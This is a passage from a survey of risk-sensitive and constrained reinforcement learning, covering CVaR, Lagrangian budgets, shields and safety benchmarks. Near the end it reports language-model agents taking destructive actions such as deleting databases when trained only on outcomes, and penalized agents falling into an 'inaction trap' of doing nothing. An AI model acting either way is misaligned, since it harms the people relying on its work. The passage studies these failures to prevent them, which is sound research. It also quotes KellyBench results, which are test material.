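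The theorem has two limits. First, it covers every conceivable sequence, including ones that can't occur in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached by only one route, the past rewards can be worked out from the current state, so a designer who knew the whole tree could construct any transformation. Second, the theorem concerns the ranking of all behaviour. For any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

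Adding the past return to the state removes the obstacle. If f is the desired utility function, the reward for each step can be f(return after the step) − f(return before the step). Without discounting, these rewards add up to f(final return), apart from a constant, and standard algorithms can maximize their sum. The change in log wealth that leads to Kelly stakes is a reward of this kind.

Optimizing CVaR takes one more step because the target b in its formula is unknown. *Beyond CVaR* credits Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with showing in 2011 that the best policy depends on the past only through a single number. This number is a budget that starts at b. The agent subtracts each reward from it and tries to end with as little left as possible. The designer solves this problem for many starting budgets and chooses the one that gives the highest CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement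 Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same budget when the agent learns its rewards from human judgements.

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives no reward until the end, when it is penalized for any shortfall. Muni and colleagues found that in runs without a fixed end, if a standard algorithm starts from bounded estimates, discounting shrinks them all to zero, so they can't be used to identify the best action. Their version rewards each reduction in the shortfall. For example, an agent with a budget of 100 that earns 60 on each of three steps receives rewards of 60, 40 and then 0. They prove that the estimates then converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

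In a test on a grid, a robot lost 1 point per step and 10 points for entering a crater, and sometimes slipped in an unintended direction. As α fell, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. At low α, the robot's policy had a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. One training run produced policies for every risk level, since each level corresponds to a different starting budget.

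The method has so far worked only with tables of values, and it must round the budget to a grid. The guaranteed error bound is the grid spacing times γ / [α(1 − γ)]. With γ = 0.99 and α = 5 percent, that is 1,980 times the spacing, so a strict guarantee for rare disasters needs a very fine grid.

### Plans that the agent later abandons

CVaR is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent can choose the best plan at the start and later prefer to break it. Suppose an agent first faces an unavoidable 4 percent chance of losing everything. If it survives, it chooses between a sure 85 and a gamble with a 99.5 percent chance of paying 100 and a 0.5 percent chance of paying nothing. At the start, the worst 5 percent of cases include the 4 percent in which the agent loses everything early. Planning to take the sure 85 gives a CVaR of 17, and planning to gamble gives 10.4, so the agent plans to take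 the 85. Once it has survived, the early loss is no longer possible and the gamble has a CVaR of 90, compared with 85 for the sure payment, so an agent that recalculates takes the gamble.

Keeping the budget in the state prevents this. The best starting budget in the example is 85, and the agent still has all of it when it makes its choice. The sure payment leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves a small one on average, so the agent takes the sure payment as planned. It should do so if the owner judges the risk once, at the start, by the plan's worst 5 percent of runs, but not if the owner reassesses the risk after each piece of news.

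Fedus and colleagues' agent with hyperbolic discounting has a similar problem. Moghimi and colleagues instead let the policy depend on time as well as state, so that it stays optimal under the original objective. Their agents reached high returns faster than Fedus and colleagues' agents in a simple environment and did better on Atari games.

### Excess caution from nested risk

Nested risk also makes an agent's plans consistent, because each decision uses the same values the agent will use later. It requires no record of past rewards. But *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) notes that applying the risk measure repeatedly compounds the bad outcomes of every step.

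Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each offering a choice between a sure 1 point and a gamble that gives 100 points with probability 0.95 and nothing otherwise. Losing a gamble has no lasting effect. Nested CVaR at 5 percent averages only the worst 5 percent of outcomes at each step, so every gamble scores zero and the agent takes the 20 sure points. Taking every gamble would give about 1,660 points on average in the worst 5 percent of complete runs. The nested score of zero is the total from losing all 20 gambles, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶.

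In the 1,000-step example, nesting added almost no excess caution, because ruin can happen only once and the agent can't recover from it. Nesting makes an agent too cautious about small, recoverable losses that would average out over the run. A designer could therefore use nested risk when ruin is the only serious danger, but it is a poor choice for an agent that also faces such losses.

### A decomposition that overstates the score

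Many researchers considered it impractical to track a running total of past rewards, because the total can take any value. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current risk level instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. Several later algorithms used this idea, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that tracking the risk level can produce the wrong policy, no matter how finely the designer divides the levels.

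In one counterexample, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and maximizes CVaR at 50 percent. In the second state it always receives 10. In the first state it can take a sure 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 50. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of its runs average 0. If it gambles, they average −14. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the method computes it as 4.

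The error comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary move. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy, and then the adversary decides how much weight to give each starting state. With weight w on the first state, the sure option scores 10 − 10w, and the gamble scores 10 − 60w or 90w − 50, whichever is larger. The adversary can reduce the sure option's score to 0 by choosing w = 1, and the gamble's to −14 by choosing w = 0.4. Chow and colleagues' method instead lets the agent choose after seeing w, so the adversary needs a single w that works against both options. Its best choice is w = 0.6, which leaves a score of 4.

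Hau and colleagues show that the decomposition gives the correct CVaR for a fixed policy that doesn't depend on the tracked risk level. For policies that do depend on it, Godbout and Durand prove that the reported score can be above the true CVaR but never below it, so the agent can seem safer than it is. They also construct a decision process in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level, and advise training a separate policy for each level that matters.

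Methods that track past rewards don't have this flaw. The same decomposition is valid for value at risk, because choosing the policy and dividing up the risk level are both maximizations in that case, so their order doesn't matter. But value at risk doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the threshold are. At a level of 5 percent, a policy with a 4 percent chance of ruin can have the same value at risk as a policy with no chance of ruin.

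### Learning from the worst runs

Even with the right objective, an agent that trains only on its worst runs may never learn from its best ones. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this blindness to success. It demonstrates the problem in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The short path passes a guard post. In 20 percent of runs a guard is there and deducts 32 points on average, sometimes far more. The short path has the higher average return, but the long path has the higher CVaR at 5 percent.

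A standard CVaR algorithm never learned to take the long path. During training, up to half of the runs in a batch of 400 took it, but the algorithm learned only from the worst 20 runs, which never included a run that took the long path. In most batches, those 20 runs reached neither the guard nor the target and all had a return of −32. Equal returns gave the algorithm no basis for changing the policy. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if the worst 25 percent of runs have equal returns and the algorithm learns from the worst 5 percent, the chance of escaping such a plateau within a million batches of 400 is below one in ten million.

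The solution has two parts. First, the algorithm starts by learning from all runs and, over the first 80 percent of training, gradually narrows to the worst 5 percent. Second, a sampler makes dangerous conditions, such as a guard that imposes a large penalty, more common in training, and the algorithm reweights the runs to correct for this. In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With the gradual narrowing alone, it learned the short path, and with the sampler alone, it still failed to learn from successful runs.

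In another experiment, an agent had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost at 1 percent by 28 percent compared with the baselines, and its agent avoided the rare accidents that a risk-neutral agent had. The standard CVaR algorithm did worse than the risk-neutral one even on CVaR. The sampler requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

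Mead and colleagues instead keep every run but cap its return. They prove that if the cap equals the value at risk of the policy with the highest CVaR, any policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR. A run whose return exceeds the cap still counts as a success, but the amount above the cap doesn't matter. The agent receives the capped return as step-by-step rewards, which without discounting are the same as the reductions in shortfall that Muni and colleagues use. Since nobody knows the right cap in advance, the algorithm gradually moves it towards the value at risk of the current policy.

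One of Mead and colleagues' tests of return capping is a betting game in which an agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six even-money bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Betting everything every round maximizes the expected total but leaves the agent with nothing 74 percent of the time. When returns are capped, the agent gains nothing from totals above the cap, so it has much less reason to risk everything. Mead and colleagues report that return capping consistently outperformed the earlier methods they compared it with.

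Even with capping, an algorithm can't learn from a disaster that doesn't occur in its training runs. If one run in 1,000 ends in ruin, most batches of 400 contain no ruin, so the algorithm learns to avoid the ordinary bad luck in their worst 5 percent instead. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst share α of runs would reduce the variance of the training signal by at least a factor of 1/α, or 20 at a level of 5 percent. Their sampler achieves only part of this gain because it can't reproduce the worst share exactly.

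### Exponential utility and heavy tails

Exponential utility counts every run, but a few extreme losses can dominate the result. With β = 0.1, a loss of 200 contributes as much to the expectation as about 22,000 losses of 100. If losses follow a Pareto distribution, the expectation is infinite for every positive β, for the same reason that Lundberg's bound fails for an insurer with Pareto claims. Every policy exposed to such losses then scores minus infinity, as with an infinite penalty for ruin. This problem wouldn't be visible during learning, because any finite sample gives a finite estimate of the score. The estimate depends mostly on the largest loss so far and can change abruptly when a larger one occurs.

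CVaR is more robust in this respect because it is finite whenever the average loss is finite, though estimating it still takes many samples when the tail is heavy.

Compounding returns create a different difficulty. In the coin toss that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent of the stake, an agent that maximizes exponential utility on a single toss stakes a fixed sum of about 0.25/β, or all its wealth if it has less. With β = 0.01, it stakes about 25, which matches the Kelly stake when the agent has 100 but is nearly everything when it has 26 and a negligible share when it has 10,000. Exponential utility suits an agent whose gains and losses don't grow with its wealth. Baumann and colleagues observe that risk-sensitive methods typically use a fixed transformation such as the exponential, whereas their method estimates one from the data.

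### Worst-case objectives

All the objectives so far assume that the probabilities are known or that the agent can learn them. A worst-case objective drops this assumption. The designer lists the environments the agent might face, and the agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected return across those environments is highest.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. It separates uncertainty that an agent can describe with probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning them. The agent averages over the first kind and assumes the worst about the second.

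In the main test of learning, one of two slot machines pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, each pull of the better machine also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The published results imply that this chance is 1 percent and that each run lasts 100 pulls, so an agent that always chooses the better machine would suffer at least one such loss in 63 percent of runs in risky worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the ordinary Bayesian agents started with an estimate that was sometimes badly wrong.

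| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate of 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the option with the highest expected reward. The worst-case rule protected the infra-Bayesian agent against a bad estimate, but a Bayesian agent with a good estimate did equally well in risky worlds and far better in safe ones. When only 1 percent of worlds are risky, always using the better machine loses at most about 10 points per run on average through catastrophes, while the infra-Bayesian agent lost about 40 by avoiding that machine. If a catastrophe really loses 1,000 points, this is too much caution.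 If the true loss is much larger or impossible to state, the same caution may be justified.

The agent may also remain cautious forever. In another test, the first machine's chance of paying was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8, and both chances could change at every step. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept doing so even if the first had paid more for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior by arguing that an opponent might be making the first machine look attractive.

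The guarantee covers only the environments on the designer's list. An agent whose list contained no risky worlds would have used the better machine without hesitation. If the list is very broad, every action leads to disaster in some environment, so comparing worst cases may no longer distinguish between actions. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only problems without states. A catastrophe subtracts 1,000 points, but the next pull offers the same choices, so these tests don't include ruin.

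## Constraints on cost and on catastrophe

An owner who will accept at most a 5 percent chance of losing the delivery robot can't easily express that limit as a penalty. A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) lets the owner state it directly. The limit usually applies to an average, which causes many of the difficulties with this approach.

### Reward under a budget

The standard reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Each action has a cost c(s, a) of zero or more as well as a reward, and the owner sets a budget d. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, use the most common form:

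maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The delivery robot can be assigned a cost of 1 for a trip that destroys it and 0 for every other trip, with no discounting. Destruction can happen only once, so the expected total cost equals the probability of destruction, and a budget of 0.05 caps that probability at 5 percent.

Without a budget, the best policy over 100 trips takes the direct route on the last 11 and has a 10.5 percent chance of losing the robot. Five direct trips carry a 4.9 percent chance and six a 5.9 percent chance, so the budget allows five. The robot should save them for the end, when its loss would forfeit the fewest deliveries. This plan earns 8,037 points on average, compared with 8,053 without the budget and 8,000 for never entering the crowd. The budget therefore cuts the risk by more than half and lowers the average score by only 16 points.

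Five direct trips leave about 0.1 percentage points of the budget unused. The optimal policy also takes the direct route on the sixth-to-last trip with a probability of about 10 percent, which raises the chance of destruction to exactly 5 percent. A constrained MDP may require this kind of randomness, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy without it.

### One update of the multiplier

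Most algorithms for constrained MDPs combine the reward and the constraint into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × [J_c(π) − d]

Here J is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected cost, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that is never negative. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The algorithm also adjusts λ as it learns, using a rule that *CSPO* (2026) gives in its standard form:

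new λ = max(0, λ + α × [J_c(π) − d])

where α is the step size. Researchers call this a primal-dual method because it alternates between improving the policy, the primal variable, and the multiplier, the dual variable. With α = 5,000, the first update for the delivery robot goes as follows:

1. The multiplier starts at 0, so the robot ignores the cost and plans 11 direct trips. Its expected cost is 0.105.
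2. This exceeds the budget by 0.055.
3. The multiplier rises to 5,000 × 0.055, or about 273.
4. With a penalty of 273 points for destruction, the robot plans eight direct trips, and its expected cost falls to 0.077.

The next two updates raise λ to 410 and 499, and the robot reduces its direct trips to seven and then five. Because five trips are slightly under budget, λ then falls by about 5, to below 498. At that level the robot plans six direct trips, and λ rises by 43. The cycle repeats indefinitely. The robot plans five direct trips after about nine in ten updates and six after the rest, so its risk averages 5 percent even though neither plan has exactly that risk.

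The value of 498 is also the rate at which the owner's points would increase with the risk budget at the optimum. Raising the budget by one percentage point would earn the owner about 5 more points.

In this example, the robot finds the best plan after every change in λ. Practical algorithms usually adjust the policy only slightly between updates to λ, so the policy lags behind λ.

### An allowance to spend

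Suppose the robot runs 100 episodes of 100 trips each, and the owner renews the 5 percent budget each episode. A robot that uses the full budget has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of surviving all 100 episodes, or about 0.6 percent. More than half of such robots are lost within 14 episodes. To cap the risk at 5 percent over all 100, the owner would have to cut the budget to about 0.05 percent per episode, a twentieth of the risk of one direct trip. A single budget for all 10,000 trips would be simpler, and the robot would save its five direct trips for the end.

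Renewing the budget does this damage only because the agent ignores deliveries in later episodes. If it counted them, it would stay out of the crowd until the last episode, even without a budget.

A limit on expected cost therefore lets the agent incur cost up to that limit whenever doing so raises its reward. The agent may not use the whole budget. Over 100 trips, a 20 percent budget would change nothing, because the robot would take only 11 direct trips without it. Tomilin and colleagues tested budgets of 15, 25 and 35 with a standard Lagrangian method and found that rewards rose with the budget. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered rewards much more than loosening it to 35 raised them.

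Discounting the cost can also weaken the limit. If the robot's cost is discounted by 0.99 per trip while its rewards are not, 11 direct trips at the end have an expected cost of only 0.041. The robot then stays within the 5 percent budget while running a 10.5 percent risk. A designer can avoid this by setting a separate safety discount factor to 1, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) did in their experiments in *Sauté RL*.

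Limiting the cost of each step, rather than the total cost, gives a different policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a total budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step, and notes that the two limits don't always correspond. For the robot, with d = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.05 percent per trip, which rules out every direct trip.

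### From early algorithms to current benchmarks

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm for training neural networks under such budgets. Each update searches for a nearby policy that improves the return and satisfies the constraints. The theory guarantees both, but the practical algorithm only approximates the theoretical update. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) dealt with cases where the update problem has no solution, by improving the reward first and then moving the policy back towards satisfying the constraint.

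In 2019 OpenAI's *Safety Gym* provided a common set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration.

Newer benchmarks run much faster. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, usually ten times per task. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was below 25. The "best" column shows on how many of the 24 tasks a method earned the highest reward among the safe methods.

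| Method | How it treats cost | Tasks where it was safe | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from the reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPOLag | learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | multiplier with a feedback controller | 79% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | limits each policy update | 83% | 6 |
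| CRPO | switches between improving reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

The plain Lagrangian method was the safest but seldom earned the most reward. On three navigation tasks, Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS from camera images. This lowered the methods' rewards and made the cost limit harder to meet. These tasks also provide little direct evidence about ruin, since most costs come from recoverable events, such as touching a hazard or exceeding a speed limit.

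Constrained methods can do much worse on harder tasks. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained three of them on simulated racing with a cost limit of 25. All three stayed within the limit on the easiest level, but every run exceeded it on the next, with average costs between 45 and 133. No method completed even one stage of the route on that level.

Average cost also doesn't show how often a policy goes over budget or by how much. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two methods on a four-legged robot. One exceeded its budget in 18 percent of episodes, by about 12 on average, and the other in 36 percent, by about 6. Averaged over all episodes, the excess was about 2.2 for both. If a small excess does no harm but a large one wrecks the robot, the second method is safer, although it exceeds its budget twice as often.

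### Violations during training

The constraint applies to the policy the algorithm is meant to find, but the policies it tries during training may violate the constraint. In the delivery example, the first three plans carried risks of 10.5, 7.7 and 6.8 percent. The algorithm also has to estimate the risk again for every update. Estimating a 5 percent chance of destruction with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 475 episodes, with about 24 robots lost.

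Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured violations throughout training. With PPO and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the cost exceeded the limit 68 percent of the time in a task where a simulated car pushes a box, and 81 percent of the time in one where a racing car drives to a goal. Their method of updating the multiplier reduced these figures to 42 and 47 percent. Their best combination, which used a different base algorithm, still exceeded the limit 29 and 34 percent of the time.

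Tables of final results omit violations that happen during training. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a humanoid robot had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods they tracked met the budget by the end of training. Three had exceeded it earlier, one by an average of more than the budget itself, and the fourth barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, every method broke the limit noticeably, because an agent has to find out which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. These violations are acceptable in a simulator but not for an owner with only one physical robot.

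### Multipliers that oscillate

An ordinary multiplier adds up all past violations, so it responds late and then overshoots. If the delivery robot's step size is 50,000 instead of 5,000, the multiplier λ jumps to 2,733 after the first update and the robot plans no direct trips. λ then falls to 233 and the robot plans nine, then none again. The plans keep cycling through 11, 0, 9 and 0 direct trips. Their average risk of 4.8 percent looks acceptable, even though two of the four plans carry far more risk than the owner allowed.

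Solving for the best multiplier at each update makes this worse. For any fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero if the policy is under budget and as large as possible if it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and change the objective to avoid it.

A common remedy is a PID controller, a device from control engineering, which makes the multiplier depend on the current violation and how fast it is changing as well as on the sum of past violations. In Tomilin and colleagues' tests, the PID version violated the budget less during training than the plain multiplier on every task where either violated it, but the plain multiplier was safe on more tasks at the end. PID controllers also need careful tuning. *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings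 was stable when an agent had several constraints. Zhang and colleagues' method adds a running estimate of the disturbances caused by noise and by the changing policy. It also tightens the budget gradually from the agent's initial cost to the intended limit, so early violations of that limit are partly deliberate.

Some researchers train a network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network may also penalize safe states that are close to dangerous ones.

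### Optima that no fixed weighting reproduces

Even a perfectly chosen multiplier may not identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that patrols a base and two sites. From the base, the agent must go to one of the sites. From a site, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base.

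A fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But no choice of fixed rewards makes the coin toss better than the alternatives. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward for each step at each site. If both site rewards are below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one site's reward is above 1 and higher than the other's, the best policy stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

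The delivery robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. When λ is exactly 498, plans with five direct trips score the same as plans with six, and so does every mixture of the two.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adding the multipliers to the state and continuing to update them after training. In the patrol, each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind at one site, and the agent goes there when the shortfall is large enough. They prove that the long-run average along a single run satisfies every constraint with probability 1, and that the average reward comes within a small, adjustable distance of the best possible. In a test with four sites, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

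This works because the agent can make up a shortfall later. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so the agent may be breaking a constraint at any given moment. A patrol can return to a neglected site, but a robot that takes too much risk and is destroyed can't make up for it by being more careful later.

### Bad cost data and infeasible starts

A budget limits only the cost that someone records. Suppose the delivery company's monitoring system logs half of all destroyed robots as ordinary shutdowns. Ten direct trips then appear to carry a 4.8 percent risk, so the robot plans ten, but the real risk is 9.6 percent. False alarms have the opposite effect. If the system wrongly reports a destroyed robot on one trip in 2,000, those reports alone use up the 5 percent budget over 100 trips. Harm to people in the crowd doesn't count unless the designer includes it in the cost.

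Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. A robot might have a fault that gives it a 10 percent chance of breaking down during the episode, whatever it does. With a step size of 5,000, its multiplier λ then rises by at least 250 at every update, without end. The robot sensibly gives up direct trips once λ passes 910, but after 100 updates λ is above 25,000. Even if someone then repairs the robot, it needs nearly 100 more updates before it makes direct trips again. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin.

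An agent can keep its average cost within a limit while exceeding that limit from some starting states. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a simulation without random transitions. Agents trained with two standard constrained methods met the limit on average, but their costs were low from some starting positions and above the limit from others.

### Limits that hold in every run

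Sootla and colleagues instead require the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1. Their method, Sauté RL, adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d and changes after each step according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ_c

where cₜ is the cost of the step and γ_c is the discount factor for safety. With γ_c = 1, z is simply the budget minus the costs so far. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty. Any policy with a finite expected score must therefore stay within budget in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero, and Sootla and colleagues prove that the best such policy solves the constrained problem. The result requires that a policy of this kind exists.

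In practice, the penalty has to be finite. For the double pendulum, where each step's ordinary cost was between 0 and 1, Sootla and colleagues used a penalty of 200. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but some violations returned at 10,000 and above, probably because such large penalties disrupted training. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks a similar variable but uses a bounded penalty, which makes it possible to prove limits on both lost reward and violations.

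The evidence for Sauté RL is mixed. In a task where the agent had to swing a pendulum upright, no test run exceeded the budget, while some runs of both the Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization did. However, with 100 test runs for each of five trained policies, a violation rate of up to about 0.6 percent could have gone unnoticed. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, a few runs went over budget. In Tomilin and colleagues' later benchmark, the PPO version met the average budget on only a quarter of the tasks and mostly behaved like PPO without constraints. An agent trained with a finite penalty can still get more reward by breaking the limit.

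The remaining budget is most useful for costs that build up gradually, such as wear or heat. It gives no warning of a single catastrophe. The delivery robot's recorded cost is zero until the trip that destroys it, so z stays at its starting value until then. Requiring survival with probability 1 would rule out the crowd.

A designer who knows the risk of each trip can track the robot's exposure instead. Each direct trip then adds −ln 0.99, about 0.0101, to a running total, whether or not anything goes wrong, and a 5 percent limit becomes a cap of −ln 0.95, about 0.0513, on that total. The cap allows five direct trips. If the total carries over from one episode to the next, the cap limits the risk over the robot's whole life. The total also shows at every step how much risk the robot's path has exposed it to, but only if the 1 percent figure is correct.

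A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups shields with action masks, which remove forbidden options from the agent's choices, and recovery policies, which take over in dangerous situations. The designer has to know which states are unsafe and how actions lead to them, and must provide a safe alternative. A shield that checks each step separately can also miss accumulated risk. If it allows any action with less than a 2 percent chance of disaster, it lets the delivery robot through the crowd on all 100 trips, and the robot has a 63 percent chance of being destroyed over those trips.

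Reachability analysis finds the states from which an agent can remain safe. It first rules out the failure states, then rules out any state where every available action might lead to a ruled-out state, and repeats this second step until no more states are ruled out. In each remaining state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it within the remaining states, and a shield can enforce that choice.

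Calculating a safe set requires an accurate model and known limits on disturbances. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the road is wet and it can brake at only 4, it needs 50 metres, so a safe set calculated for a dry road includes states in which a crash is unavoidable. Excluding every state from which failure is possible, however unlikely, would also exclude all states in the crowd.

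For agents that learn from recorded data, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the safe set depend on the remaining budget. In four simulated navigation tasks, one version of its method had average costs between 0.72 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is the budget. The standard deviations were as high as 1.33, so some results were probably well over budget.

### Forbidden actions in language-model agents

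*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalizes language-model agents for each forbidden action. An agent that phones a bank on a customer's behalf, for example, should follow rules that don't determine whether the call succeeds, such as not calling outside business hours. Training that rewards only the outcome gives the agent no incentive to follow these rules, and breaking them often makes success more likely.

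Li and Shi keep the reward for the outcome and add a second signal for individual actions. Programmed rules check each action against the situation just before it. They penalize forbidden actions and credit actions that fulfil an obligation, such as completing a required check. The algorithm applies each penalty or credit to the text that produced the action, and it scales the two kinds of reward separately so that neither overwhelms the other. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, and the algorithm does not adjust it to meet a budget.

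The second signal also helps the agent learn from failure. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and the agent learns nothing from it. But when only some of the failed attempts deleted important files, the penalty lowers their scores, so training reinforces the others.

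The main test with real commands used TerminalBench, in which an agent works in an isolated computer environment. The rules penalized destructive actions such as deleting a database. The table shows averages over five training runs with a small language model, Qwen3-4B.

| | Outcome reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |
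| Tasks solved | 12.2% | 9.7% |

The difference in tasks solved is within the variation between runs. Because the model solved so few tasks either way, the test can't show whether a more capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalties. In simpler simulated tasks, agents trained with the full method solved most tasks and broke almost no rules. On TerminalBench, the model still committed about two violations for every three episodes, which is too many if a single one can destroy something irreplaceable.

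Penalties alone can stop an agent from doing anything. When Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems using only a penalty for invalid steps, its success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because an agent that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the inaction trap. It also appeared in simulated airline customer service when the rules had little to do with the task. The agent never took the risky actions, so it never broke the rule about confirming before an action.

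To avoid the trap, Li and Shi recommend penalizing specific actions rather than a lack of progress, keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive, and pairing each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour. The agent must also encounter that behaviour during training, so they include a few scripted demonstrations. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. No reward-based method taught the agent to do this, because it never tried it. With a single demonstration added, it succeeded on every new example.

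The rules also have to be precise. Li and Shi replaced the programmed rules with the model's own judgement of whether it had broken a rule. The model flagged every violation, but about 6 percent of the cases it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on these judgements averaged 0.94 violations per episode and solved no tasks. Agents trained with the programmed rules averaged 0.38 violations and solved 33 percent of tasks, although the spread suggests that only one of the three training runs succeeded.

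Li and Shi phase out the penalties once the agent reliably follows the rules. Lipton and colleagues' experiments with forgetting suggest that an agent should be tested for relapses if it keeps training after that. The designer also has to think of each rule in advance, and a destructive command that no rule covers carries no penalty.

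## What language-model agents do when they can go broke

Language-model agents already manage money in simulations and in a few real businesses, and some of them go broke. This may be because they maximize expected value, like the coin-tossing agent that stakes everything on every toss. If so, an agent should stake all it has on a compounding bet it believes is favourable, and nothing on a bet it believes is unfavourable. A test of this has to distinguish between a model's stated attitude to risk, the stake it plans and the stake it places.

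### A season of football bets

In *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), five language models each bet through a simulated season of English Premier League football five times. Before each of the season's 120 matchdays, the agent saw the matches and the bookmakers' odds. It could write code and train forecasting models on three decades of results, then bet on who would win or how many goals the teams would score. It had to bet at least a penny on every matchday. The score for each matchday was the change in log wealth, the reward that Kelly stakes maximize.

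| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

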